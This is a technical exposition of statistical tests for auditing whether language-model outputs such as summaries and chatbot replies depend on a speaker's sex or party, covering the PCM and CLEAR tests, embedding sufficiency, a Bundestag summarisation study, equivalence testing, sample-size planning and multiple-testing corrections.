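Lundborg and colleagues' projected covariance measure (PCM) uses part of the data to learn which function of the output to test. Its null hypothesis is that X, which can be a whole embedding, does not help predict the average of another variable once Z is known. If that variable is a two-valued A, coded as 0 or 1, the hypothesis is E(A | X, Z) = E(A | Z). This is the same as X ⊥ A | Z, because the average of a 0–1 variable is the probability that it equals 1.

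In outline, the test has three steps:

1. On one half of the data, estimate how much X changes the predicted probability of group 1, compared with a prediction from Z alone. Call this function h(x, z). The full method gives less weight to h where A is harder to predict.
2. On the other half, predict A from Z and compute the residuals. Subtract from h its own prediction from Z.
3. Multiply the two results for each person, divide the average product by its standard error, and reject if the result is large and positive.

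In the chatbot example, h would be positive for technical replies on health and negative for those on defence, so the differences would add up instead of cancelling. The test needs enough data to learn h, and it still needs accurate regressions on Z because the impossibility theorem applies to this null hypothesis too. The p-value depends on the random split, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend a version that combines several splits.

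A more obvious approach is to compare the accuracy of predictions with and without X on separate parts of the data, but this is much less sensitive than the PCM. Let τ be the average squared difference between E(A | X, Z) and E(A | Z). In simple linear models, the PCM can detect a τ of about 1/n, while the comparison of accuracies needs a τ of about 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, these are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

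Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, explain that embedding X cannot make such tests invalid, although embedding Z can.

### CLEAR

Learning h is difficult when X has hundreds of coordinates. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called CLEAR that avoids this step and needs only a regression on Z.

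1. On one half of the data, fit a regression that predicts A from Z.
2. On the other half, compute the residuals r_i.
3. Link each output to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space, where k is n^(1/4) rounded up and n is the number of outputs in this half.
4. Add up over all linked pairs and compute T = Σ r_i r_j / √(Σ r_i² r_j²). Reject if T is far from zero in either direction. (The published statistic has the opposite sign.)

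If X ⊥ A | Z, the products average zero. If similar outputs tend to go to the same group even after adjusting for Z, neighbours' residuals tend to have the same sign and T is positive. A pair adds little to the numerator if the topic already made its shared group likely. In the parliamentary example, women give 80% of health speeches, so a woman's health speech has a residual of 0.2, while a woman's defence speech has a residual of 0.8. Two neighbouring summaries of women's health speeches therefore add 0.04 to the numerator, and two of women's defence speeches add 0.64.

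A second version swaps the two halves and adds the results, so every observation contributes to the test. In the simulations, this cross-fitted version was consistently more powerful.

If the GCM's two regressions are equally accurate, CLEAR's single regression has to be more accurate than either of them, because its errors can look like dependence. Summaries of similar speeches are often neighbours, and the regression is likely to make similar errors for them. It is enough for the root mean squared error of CLEAR's regression to shrink faster than n^(−5/16), compared with n^(−1/4) for each GCM regression. For n = 10,000 these rates are 0.056 and 0.1, although the constants also matter.

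Liu and colleagues checked the tests' false alarm rates on two collections of replies, one written by people and the other by language models. They kept the real embeddings and adjustment variables but simulated the response from the adjustment variables alone, so the null hypothesis was true. At the 5% level, CLEAR rejected in 4.8% to 6.0% of replications, while some competing tests rejected in up to 81%. The competing tests, which did not include the PCM, either compare predictions with and without X or fit a further model to the residuals. In other simulations, the false alarm rate reached 7.8% for CLEAR, 9.0% for the PCM and 95.6% for one competitor.

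CLEAR also detected nonlinear relationships well. With 1,000 observations, the cross-fitted version detected a quadratic effect 96.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the best competing method. One competing method did slightly better on a linear effect, but it also gave false alarms 11.4% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the embeddings of 3,400 chatbot-style replies written by people helped predict human quality ratings, after adjusting for length and the number of ratings. Cross-fitted CLEAR gave p = 0.002 and the PCM gave 0.077. For an older language model's preferences between 3,000 pairs of replies, CLEAR gave 0.0008 and the PCM gave 0.21. Each figure is twice the median p-value from 200 random splits, which controls the false alarm rate if each split's p-value is valid. An auditor could use the same method with the user's group in place of the rating, but none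 of these experiments tested a protected attribute.

CLEAR can miss differences that change direction with Z. If a chatbot is warmer to women on health and warmer to men on defence, two equally warm replies, one on each topic, may be neighbours with residuals of opposite signs, and their product cancels part of the signal. Less of the signal is lost when the embedding separates topics, because most neighbours then share a topic. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing neighbours that are close in both X and Z, but they do not specify how much weight to give each.

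## Adjusting for a source text through its embedding

When Z is a whole speech, the usual tests of conditional independence cannot use it directly. They require a regression on Z, a distance between values of Z or a distribution given Z, and nobody can construct these reliably from raw text. Simnacher and colleagues therefore turn the speech and its summary into vectors and run an existing test on those. They use this method, which they call an embedded conditional independence test, to check whether a summary reveals the speaker's sex or party beyond what the speech reveals.

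### Two embeddings with different risks

Let f(X) be the embedding of the summary and ψ(Z) the embedding of the speech. Like any function of the output, f can hide a difference but can't create one.

A poor choice of ψ can cause a false alarm. In the earlier parliamentary example, adjusting for topic removed the entire 24-percentage-point gap between the sexes in emotional summaries. Suppose ψ maps every speech to the same vector. Adjusting for ψ(Z) then leaves the gap unchanged, and a good test will reject even though X ⊥ A | Z is true. More data makes this false alarm more likely, because X does depend on A given ψ(Z).

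Real embeddings lose less information than this, but they can still lose information needed for the adjustment. Thams and Lundborg give the example of an online post whose embedding captures its topic but not its opinion. If the opinion affects both how polite the replies are and how many votes they get, politeness and votes will still be related after adjusting for the embedding.

### Sufficient embeddings

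Simnacher and colleagues prove that X ⊥ A | Z carries over to the vectors if ψ(Z) keeps all the information in the speech about A, or all the information in the speech about f(X):

A ⊥ Z | ψ(Z) or f(X) ⊥ Z | ψ(Z).

They call such an embedding sufficient. The idea resembles the "causally sufficient embeddings" that *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) introduced for estimating causal effects from documents.

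The proof is short when A has two values and the first condition holds. If X ⊥ A | Z, then

P(A = 1 | f(X), Z) = P(A = 1 | Z) = P(A = 1 | ψ(Z)).

The first equality comes from the null hypothesis and the second from sufficiency. The probability of group 1 therefore depends only on ψ(Z). Averaging over all speeches with the same f(X) and ψ(Z) gives P(A = 1 | f(X), ψ(Z)) = P(A = 1 | ψ(Z)), so f(X) ⊥ A | ψ(Z).

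Either condition is enough. An embedding that records only the topic is sufficient if nothing else in the speech affects f(X), even if the speaker's choice of words also reveals their sex. A simpler f makes this condition easier to meet, but a very simple f may miss the difference the auditor is looking for.

A weaker condition is enough for tests that only ask whether X helps to predict the average of A, such as the projected covariance measure (PCM). The embedding then has to satisfy

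E(A | Z) = E(A | ψ(Z)).

If A is age, the embedding must preserve the speaker's expected age but can lose information about the spread around it. If A is sex, coded 0 or 1, the weaker condition is the same as the first condition above. The same is true of party if each party gets its own 0–1 variable.

Simnacher and colleagues accept that no learned embedding is likely to satisfy either version exactly. In practice, the part of E(A | Z) that the embedding misses has to be small compared with 1/√n, so an embedding good enough for 1,000 speeches may not be good enough for 50,000.

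An embedding can also contain too much. If ψ(Z) includes the speaker's sex, then f(X) ⊥ A | ψ(Z) holds whatever the summary contains, and the test has no power. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) deals with a related problem in estimating the effects of texts on readers. Its method requires every value of the representation to be possible both with and without the feature under study, a condition it calls "uniquely fragile" for text. Political speeches come close to breaking this condition. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) reports 88.6% accuracy in predicting a speaker's party from their speeches, after leaving out the 10% of speakers with the fewest speeches. A summary can add little information about a speaker's party when the speech already nearly determines it.

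### Simulations with an artificial attribute

An auditor can't check sufficiency from the data. Sufficiency is a statement of conditional independence, so Shah and Peters' impossibility theorem applies to it too. Simnacher and colleagues suggest a simulation instead. They took real speeches from the German parliament, with real summaries, and gave each pair an artificial attribute. The attribute's probability depended only on an embedding of the speech, so the null hypothesis was true. They then ran the PCM with various embeddings and counted the false rejections.

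In one set of simulations, the attribute came from the embedding model Qwen3. When the test adjusted for three other embeddings but not Qwen3's, the false rejection rate for a two-valued attribute rose from 6% with 1,000 speeches to 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding a representation trained to predict the attribute lowered the 86% to 38%. When the test included the Qwen3 embedding, the rate was at most 12% with 10,000 speeches. These percentages are rough because each comes from 50 simulated data sets. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

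Leaving out the necessary embedding didn't always matter. When the attribute came from a different model, Jina, the highest false rejection rate for two-valued and multi-valued attributes was about 13%, with or without the Jina embedding. The other embeddings evidently preserved most of the relevant information. The auditor doesn't know which of these simulations the real attribute resembles, so a good result for an artificial attribute provides only limited reassurance.

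Using many embeddings protects against false alarms but reduces power. Simnacher and colleagues also made the attribute depend on a part of the summary's Jina embedding that the speech's embedding could not predict. With 1,000 speeches, a test using only the Jina embeddings detected this dependence every time, while tests with additional embeddings detected it at most about 10% of the time. With 5,000 speeches and a two-valued attribute, the tests with additional embeddings detected it between 55% and 97% of the time.

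### The Bundestag study

For the main study, Simnacher and colleagues used an archive of speeches from 1949 to May 2022. The data for sex contained 169,463 speeches, 71% of them by men, and the data for party contained 179,925 speeches by members of seven parliamentary groups. They set aside about 70% of each for training embeddings, which left 50,839 speeches for testing sex and 53,978 for testing party, or slightly fewer where a model failed to write a summary.

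Two language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B, summarised each speech in three or four sentences. The prompt asked for an objective summary of the main arguments and political positions. Gemma always chose the most probable next token, while Qwen sampled at temperature 0.7.

The researchers used two kinds of embedding. The first combined four general embedding models. The second, which they call learned, came from a German encoder with 134 million parameters. They trained this encoder to predict the speaker's sex or party, once from the speeches and once from the summaries. They computed the PCM statistic T on half of the test data, about 26,000 speeches, and rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if T was above 1.645.

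| Embedding of the speech | Embedding of the summary | Sex, Gemma | Sex, Qwen | Party, Gemma | Party, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 24.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| General and learned | General and learned | 4.2 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| General and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 20.0 |

All sixteen tests rejected the null hypothesis, and the largest p-value was 0.0002. But for Gemma, adding the learned representations cut T from 24.7 to 4.2 for sex and from 34.7 to 11.9 for party, probably because the learned representation of the speech contained information about the speaker that all four general embeddings had missed. Much of the first row therefore reflects poor adjustment for the speech, not anything added by the summary. The number of coordinates doesn't explain the fall, because the last row uses 768 and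 the first uses 1,120.

The statistics are higher for Qwen in all eight comparisons. Simnacher and colleagues don't conclude that Qwen's summaries reveal more, because T also depends on the embeddings and on how well the regressions fit.

### Four other explanations

Simnacher and colleagues discuss four ways in which their tests could have rejected without any real dependence.

The most obvious possibility is that even the combined embedding of the speech is insufficient. The main evidence against this is a comparison of the last two rows, which use the same embedding of the summary. Adding the four general embeddings to the learned embedding of the speech changed T only slightly, so the general embeddings seem to add little. For sex and Gemma, however, T fell by about a quarter, from 4.6 to 3.5, so something may still have been missing. The simulations reached only 10,000 speeches, and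 false alarms from an insufficient embedding become more common as the sample grows.

Inaccurate regressions could also cause false alarms. The adjustment uses between 768 and 1,888 coordinates, which is a lot for 26,000 speeches, and the usual error bounds don't guarantee the test's level here. But the resulting bias should grow with the number of coordinates, and T didn't. In the simulations, tests with a similar number of coordinates and fewer speeches held their level for two-valued and multi-valued attributes when the embedding was sufficient. The simulated attribute suited the regressions, though, so the results are weaker evidence about a real attribute with a more complicated relation to the speech.

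The information may also come from the embedding models rather than the summarisers. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of text for training language models that includes 0.32 billion tokens of Bundestag proceedings. This doesn't show that any of the models in the study used that collection, but it makes it plausible that their training data included some of the speeches. An embedding model that had seen a speech with its speaker's name might place the text near others by the same person. The learned representations reduce this risk but don't remove it, because their encoder was already trained on large collections of German text (*ModernGBERT*, 2025).

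The researchers also split the data by speech, not by speaker, so the same politicians appear in the training and test data, and the classifier could learn to recognise them. This would cause a rejection only if it affected speeches and summaries differently, because the test adjusts for whatever the speech's embedding reveals. Getting the same result with both summarisers doesn't rule out this explanation, because the study used the same embedding models for both.

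Finally, the formula for T treats the speeches as independent, but they are not. The whole archive has about 68 speeches per speaker, and a speaker's recorded sex is the same in every one. For Gemma and sex, T would fall from 4.2 to 1.645 if the true variance were 6.5 times the assumed one. By the design-effect formula, 20 speeches per speaker, with a correlation of 0.29 between speeches by the same speaker, would increase the variance that much. The result for party is harder to explain this way, since the true variance would have to be 52 times the assumed one to reduce T from 11.9 to 1.645. An auditor could deal with both problems by keeping each speaker in one part of the split and computing the standard error from totals per speaker.

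### What the null hypothesis means for a fixed model

Simnacher and colleagues introduce their test with the example of a model that frames one party's speeches more critically than another's. But X ⊥ A | Z still holds if a model detects a speaker's party or sex from the wording alone and writes less favourable summaries as a result. Failing to reject this independence is therefore no evidence that a model treats speakers equally.

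Simnacher and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis could fail because memorised training data can give the model information about the speaker that isn't in the speech. If the training data included the speech with the speaker's name attached, or other texts by the same person, the summary might contain phrases or framing associated with that person.

They demonstrate this with a simple prediction model. Z consists of ten independent normal variables, and A is the first of them plus random noise. The model predicts A by averaging its values in the k most similar training cases. For new cases, the predictions contain no information about A beyond what Z provides, and the PCM rejected about 5% of the time. A case from the training data is its own nearest neighbour, so with k = 2, half of its prediction is its own value of A, including the noise that Z doesn't reveal. The PCM rejected more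 often for these cases, and most often when k was small.

Thams and Lundborg argue that the null hypothesis holds by construction for text from a language model with fixed weights, however the weights were obtained. Dependence can arise only if one also treats the weights as random and related to the speeches in the sample. Every summary in an audit comes from the same weights, so a test designed for independent observations may not be valid for that kind of dependence. On this view, a rejection for a fixed model is a false positive caused by the embedding or a poorly calibrated test.

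The two positions differ over what counts as the population. In an archive where every speech is unique, the exact text determines who gave it, so a summary can't add any information about the speaker. Memorisation matters only in an imagined larger population where a man or a woman could have given the same speech. The test predicts A from an embedding rather than the exact text, using patterns shared by many speeches, and rejects if the summary improves that prediction. The summary could improve it because the model has memorised who gave the speech, or because the summary makes clear something in the speech that the embedding left out or the regression failed to use.

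### How much bias an insufficient embedding causes

Thams and Lundborg derive a formula for the effect of what the embedding misses. Let X now be a single score for the summary, and let A be a number. The part of the prediction of X that the embedding discards is

Δ_X = E(X | Z) − E(X | ψ(Z)),

and Δ_A is the same for A. After adjusting for the embedding, the residual of X is

X − E(X | ψ(Z)) = [X − E(X | Z)] + Δ_X,

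and likewise for A. Multiply the two residuals and take the average. The term in square brackets averages zero for every speech, while Δ_A is fixed once the speech is known, so their product averages zero. The same goes for the other cross term. If X ⊥ A | Z, the product of the two bracketed terms averages zero as well. Only the average of Δ_X × Δ_A is left. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two residuals gives the correlation that the test will find, in absolute value:

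ρ = |λ| × √(R_X² × R_A²).

λ is the correlation between the two discarded parts. R_X² is a partial R-squared value, the share of X's remaining variance that the full text would explain after adjusting for the embedding. R_A² is the same share for A. The square root is the geometric mean of the two shares.

The parliamentary example illustrates the formula when the embedding discards the topic. The chance of an emotional summary is 0.6 for health and 0.2 for defence, so Δ_X is 0.2 or −0.2. The variance of X is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and R_X² = 0.04/0.24 = 0.167. The chance that the speaker is a woman is 0.8 for health and 0.2 for defence, so Δ_A is 0.3 or −0.3, and R_A² = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Both discarded parts depend only on topic and always have the same sign, so λ = 1. The formula gives ρ = √(0.167 × 0.36) = 0.245, which equals the correlation between sex and emotional language in the original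 table.

The formula also shows that an embedding doesn't have to be sufficient. If it misses one aspect of the speech that affects X and a different, unrelated aspect that affects A, then λ = 0 and there is no bias. This applies to tests based on the correlation of residuals, such as the generalised covariance measure, but tests for every kind of dependence require stronger conditions on the embedding.

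### Testing with a tolerance

If the auditor can set an upper limit on the geometric mean √(R_X² × R_A²), the same limit applies to the bias, because |λ| is at most 1. Thams and Lundborg call this limit a tolerance, and their robust test rejects only if the observed correlation is significantly above it.

In their example, the auditor assumes that, for both X and A, predictions from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10% larger than that of the best predictions from the full text. R_X² and R_A² are then at most 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091, so the tolerance is 0.091. Suppose the estimated correlation is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.02. An ordinary test gives 0.12/0.02 = 6 and a p-value below 10⁻⁸. The robust test gives (0.12 − 0.091)/0.02 = 1.45 and a p-value of about 0.07, so it doesn't reject at the 0.05 level. It would reject for any tolerance below about 0.12 − 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.087,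 a threshold Thams and Lundborg call the robustness value.

The data can show that a tolerance is too low but not that it is high enough. If a second embedding improves the predictions of both X and A, the first one must have missed at least that much. But this check can easily miss the problem. In an experiment with real forum posts and artificial outcomes, a second embedding contained everything that the first had missed, and the true geometric mean was 0.109. The median estimate was zero at every sample size because the second embedding's 768 extra coordinates added too much estimation error. Thams and Lundborg suggest adding a single predicted value for X and one for A instead.

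If the tolerance is too small, false alarms can return, as they did when it was set at half the true value and the discarded parts were perfectly correlated. Too large a tolerance reduces the test's power. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and a sufficient embedding, a tolerance of 0.1 reduced the power against one effect from 90% to 4%.

### An experiment with a true null hypothesis

Thams and Lundborg also tested the method on generated text for which the null hypothesis was certain to be true. They took 3,000 posts from online discussion groups and had a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, write a reader's comment and a newsletter summary for each. The model wrote the two texts in separate calls, so they were independent given the post. X was a sentiment score for the comment. The experiment had no protected attribute, so a similar score for the summary took the place of A.

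Before adjustment, the correlation between the two scores was 0.516, because a gloomy post tends to produce both a gloomy comment and a gloomy summary. Adjusting perfectly for the post would have reduced it to zero. Adjusting for embeddings from two common encoders reduced it only to 0.215 and 0.232. The ordinary test rejected the true null hypothesis with every embedding tested.

Thams and Lundborg adjusted for Qwen's internal vectors for the post, averaged over its tokens, and found a remaining correlation of about the same size as with the encoders. The averaging may have lost information, or the regressions may have failed to extract it. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using a model's internal vectors to separate the feature of a generated text that interests the researcher from other features that could distort the result,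 but Thams and Lundborg didn't test that method directly.

Generating the texts repeatedly did work. The researchers collected 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for each post. Two independent comments on the same post share only what the post determines, so the covariance of their scores across posts equals the variance of E(X | Z). Comparing this with the variance that the embedding can predict gives R_X². The same calculation for the summaries gives R_A², and pairing comments with independently generated summaries gives λ, which was between 0.64 and 0.72. The formula then predicted the remaining correlation to within 0.006 for every embedding. A robust test using the bias measured this way had approximately the right level.

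An insufficient embedding can also make a real association look weaker than it is. Thams and Lundborg studied 49,050 replies to 18,743 Reddit comments. They first compared replies to the same comment, which adjusts for the comment without any embedding, and found a correlation of 0.094 between a reply's politeness and its score. When they adjusted for various embeddings of the comment instead, the correlation was between 0.062 and 0.072.

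### What the Bundestag rejections show

In the Bundestag study, an auditor can measure R_X² by asking Qwen for 20 summaries of one speech. R_A² and λ remain unknown because the auditor can't have 20 randomly chosen politicians write the same speech.

For Gemma, R_X² is 1 and doesn't need to be measured. Gemma always generated the most probable token, so with its weights fixed, each summary is an exact function of the speech. Anything left in the summary's score after adjusting for the embedding must therefore come from something in the speech that the embedding did not capture. With R_X² equal to 1, the bias is |λ| × √R_A².

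The embedding would have to miss only a little about the speaker to produce these results, according to a rough calculation. If the sizes of the two residuals are roughly unrelated, the correlation between the residuals is T divided by the square root of the number of speeches used to compute T. For sex, this is 4.2/√25,400, or about 0.026. R_A² then needs to be only 0.026², or 0.07%, if λ = 1, and about 0.3% if λ = 0.5. For party, the corresponding values are about 0.5% and 2%. The true value of λ is unknown, but the PCM searches for the function of the summary that best predicts what the speech's embedding leaves unexplained about A, which tends to make λ larger.

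Losses of this size are plausible. The four general embeddings lost enough information to raise T for sex from about 4 to 25. The learned embedding came from an encoder with 134 million parameters, whereas the summaries came from models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, prompted to pick out political positions. A few sentences from such a model could easily make a speaker's party clearer than the encoder's representation of a long speech does. The summary would then improve the prediction even if the model had memorised nothing.

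The rejections are therefore good evidence that the summaries helped to predict party beyond what the regressions got from the speech embeddings. The evidence is somewhat weaker for sex, where correlated speeches could account for the result. The rejections are weak evidence of memorisation. Simnacher and colleagues say that they can't rule out that the embedding was insufficient, and that the test doesn't identify the mechanism. Thams and Lundborg go further, concluding that without a well-justified tolerance it is hard to tell a rejection from an artefact of the embedding.

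An auditor could check for memorisation more directly by running the same test on speeches by politicians who entered public life after the summarisers' training data ended, since the models can't have memorised anything about them. If the residual correlations were as large as before, memorisation would not be needed to explain them, but if they disappeared in a sample of similar size, the case for memorisation would be much stronger.

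## Effect size, sample size and repeated testing

In the Bundestag study, the test for sex on Gemma's summaries had a p-value of about 0.00001, but the correlation was only about 0.026. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so a small p-value doesn't show that a disparity is large, and a disparity may exist even when the p-value is large.

Suppose a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With n replies per group and an observed gap d between the averages, the test statistic is z = d√(n/2). A gap of 0.28 with 100 replies per group and a gap of 0.0028 with a million replies per group both give z = 1.98 and a p-value of 0.048.

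### How many replies an audit needs

To plan an audit, the auditor chooses the smallest gap worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent replies per group is

n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)²/d².

Detecting a difference of d = 0.1 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level takes about 1,570 replies per group. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples that number. If several replies share a name, the auditor multiplies the number by the design effect.

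An audit with 100 replies per group will usually miss a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, because its power to detect one is only 11%. With a million replies per group, the test has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.004 standard deviations. When the gap is that small, a random reply from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random reply from the other group 50.1% of the time, a difference no user would notice.

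*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) audits language models using about 2 billion data points. It averages the scores for each entity before testing, so the sample size is the number of entities. This stops the test from treating repeated scores for one entity as independent evidence, but with enough entities a trivial gap would still be statistically significant.

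The formula applies to averages. For a more complicated test, the auditor can plant a difference of known size in the data and check whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical triage rankings. They planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.50, and the analysis estimated them as 0.08 and 0.48. The confidence interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero, so their audit could have missed a real disparity of that size.

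### Testing for near-independence

To report that two groups get nearly the same treatment, an auditor needs evidence against a meaningful gap. Equivalence testing provides it by reversing the hypotheses. The auditor chooses a tolerance δ, and the null hypothesis is that the true gap Δ is at least that large in either direction:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ.

The usual method, from drug regulation, is to run two one-sided tests with null hypotheses Δ ≥ δ and Δ ≤ −δ, and to require that both be rejected. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

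Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend three possible verdicts. An audit passes if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance, fails if it is entirely outside, and otherwise has insufficient information. With a tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations, the results might look like this:

| Replies per group | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
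|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 | No | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | No | Pass |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Pass |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.23 | Yes | Fail |

An ordinary test would give a more favourable result for the audit with 500 replies than for the one with 20,000, even though only the larger audit shows that the gap is small.

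For an 80% chance of passing at this tolerance, an audit needs about 1,710 replies per group if the true gap is zero and about 4,950 if it is 0.05. Huang and Hooker's planning formula uses only one of the two limits. For a true gap of zero, it gives about 1,240 replies per group, which is enough for only a 60% chance of passing.

Huang and Hooker applied the method to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. One tolerance, from a draft Colorado regulation, was 5% of the average premium, or about $19 in these data. All 34 companies failed. After adjustment for risk and for location in Chicago, drivers in mostly non-white zip codes paid $34 to $158 more per year. Whether a company passes depends on the width of the interval, and the usual standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6 because an insurer always gives the same driver the same quote. Huang and Hooker present the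 result as an illustration. The data cover a single type of driver, and the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk.

This design puts the burden of proof on the company. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put it on the auditor when the goal is to certify a violation. Their null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance, because a false accusation can do serious harm. In large samples, their test's false alarm rate equals the chosen level when the true gap equals the tolerance, and approaches zero when the gap is smaller. For early screening, where a missed disparity may do more harm than an extra warning, they offer more sensitive tests that exceed the usual false alarm rate when the gap is near the tolerance. A small audit has too little data to prove either compliance or a violation, so its result depends on which of the two is the null hypothesis.

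### Who sets the tolerance, and on what scale

Regulators have set a few tolerances, such as Colorado's 5%. There is no agreed figure for generated text, so developers and researchers choose their own. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of a speech detector, allows a difference in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points between groups of speakers, with 99% confidence. How strict that is depends on the error rate. Accuracies of 99% and 97% are within the tolerance, but one group's error rate is three times the other's.

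Vohra and Ravikiran took their tolerances from an earlier study that had found racial differences in how models allocate charitable aid. In hiring, their models rated applications with Black-associated names 0.047 points higher than those with White-associated names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Before correction for multiple tests, this gap was significantly different from zero. It was also significantly smaller than the tolerance of 0.090. For rankings, they could exclude a penalty of the published size in hiring but not in lending or triage. A tolerance taken from a published effect can show whether that effect recurs, but it doesn't establish how much disparity is acceptable.

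An auditor can also leave the tolerance to the reader by reporting the smallest one that the data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a different question, whether language models can report on their own computation, with more than 11,000 paired trials. For an estimated AUC above ½, the smallest tolerance at the 5% level is

(estimated AUC − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error.

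If the AUC is 0.512 and its standard error is 0.005, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.020 above the chance level of 0.5. The auditor can then report that the AUC is significantly above chance and also that it is less than about 0.52.

If scores are normal with equal variances, a tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of 0.528 and a total variation distance of 0.04. Rare harms barely change any measure based on averages. If a chatbot insults one user in 1,000 from one group and nobody from the other, the groups' average scores may differ by far less than 0.1 standard deviations.

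Total variation covers every kind of difference, but an auditor can't put a useful upper limit on it for free text. Suppose a chatbot randomly split all possible replies into two halves and drew each group's replies from a different half. The total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, but with 10^250 possible replies, no realistic sample would reveal the split to an auditor who didn't know it. A classifier's AUC has a similar limitation, because a better classifier might detect a difference that the first one missed. An auditor who claims near-independence therefore has to name the score or classifier used.

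(These tolerances concern the disparity itself, whereas Thams and Lundborg's tolerance allows for information that an embedding of the source text loses.)

### Estimates that are too high when nothing is there

Estimates of dependence can be large even when the truth is zero. Mutual information measures how much a word reveals about the list that it came from. For word w and list a, it is

I = Σ_w Σ_a p(w, a) log[p(w, a)/(p(w)p(a))],

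which is zero if words are independent of the list. The plug-in estimate replaces the probabilities with the observed shares. In a finite sample, each word occurs slightly more often in one list by chance, and the formula counts all these imbalances as information. They cannot cancel, because mutual information is never negative.

With W different words, G groups and N words of text in total, the average excess is approximately (W − 1)(G − 1)/(2N). For 1,001 different words, two groups and 10,000 words of text, this is 1,000/20,000, or 0.05 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The estimate would vary by only about 0.002 around that value, so it would look precise. A real mutual information of 0.05 nats would correspond to a gap of more than 0.6 standard deviations between two normally distributed groups.

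With 100,000 words of text, the excess falls to 0.005 nats. A chatbot that writes longer replies could therefore appear less biased than one that writes shorter replies, even when neither is biased. A permutation test of independence is still valid because the shuffled data have the same excess, but the raw estimate is not a usable effect size.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, showed that this bias can reverse a historical conclusion. They studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016, which contained 508,352 different two-word phrases. Let q_R(j) and q_D(j) be the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j. An observer who starts with no opinion and hears phrase j gives the speaker a probability of being Republican of

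ρ(j) = q_R(j)/(q_R(j) + q_D(j)).

Partisanship is the probability that this observer gives to the speaker's true party, on average:

π = ½ Σ_j q_R(j)ρ(j) + ½ Σ_j q_D(j)(1 − ρ(j)).

If the parties speak alike, π is ½. In the plug-in estimate, a phrase used by only one speaker, a Republican, has ρ = 1, as if it identified Republicans perfectly. That single chance use raises both the phrase's estimated frequency among Republicans and its apparent power to identify them.

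Gentzkow and colleagues measured the bias by assigning parties to speakers at random. This made the true value of π ½ in every session, but the plug-in estimate was far above it. The bias also changed over time with the amount of speech, so the estimates from the real and random data rose and fell together. Taken at face value, the plug-in estimates implied that speech had been much more partisan in the past. A substantial bias remained even after they dropped the rarest 99% of phrases.

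They used two corrections:

- The leave-out estimator computes ρ for each speaker from everyone else's speeches, so one person's unusual phrases can't count as evidence about that person's party.
- The penalised estimator fits a model of phrase choice that shrinks party differences towards zero unless the data strongly support them. It also adjusts for characteristics such as state and sex.

Both gave values close to ½ when parties were assigned at random. With the real party labels, partisanship was low and fairly steady until the early 1990s and then rose sharply. After hearing a one-minute speech, the observer would give the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009.

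A different method supports the recent rise. Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, placed senators on a scale using their word choices but not their party labels, so the model couldn't have fitted the labels by accident. The gap between the parties also grew rapidly from the early 1990s. The data begin in 1981, however, so they can't confirm the long flat period before that. Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, later published a replication of the congressional study using an unsupervised model.

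An auditor of chatbot replies can use the leave-out method by treating each name as a speaker. For each name, the auditor uses the replies to all the other names to find which words distinguish the lists.

### Many groups and many tests

Twelve groups, as in the library audit, make 66 pairs. If all twelve get the same treatment and the auditor compares the average scores of every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a pair counts as different only if its p-value is at most 0.05/66, or about 0.00076. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests are related. With the correction, detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,550 replies per group instead of 1,570.

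An auditor looking for problems to investigate may accept a few false leads and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate at a chosen level q. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the findings with the k smallest p-values.

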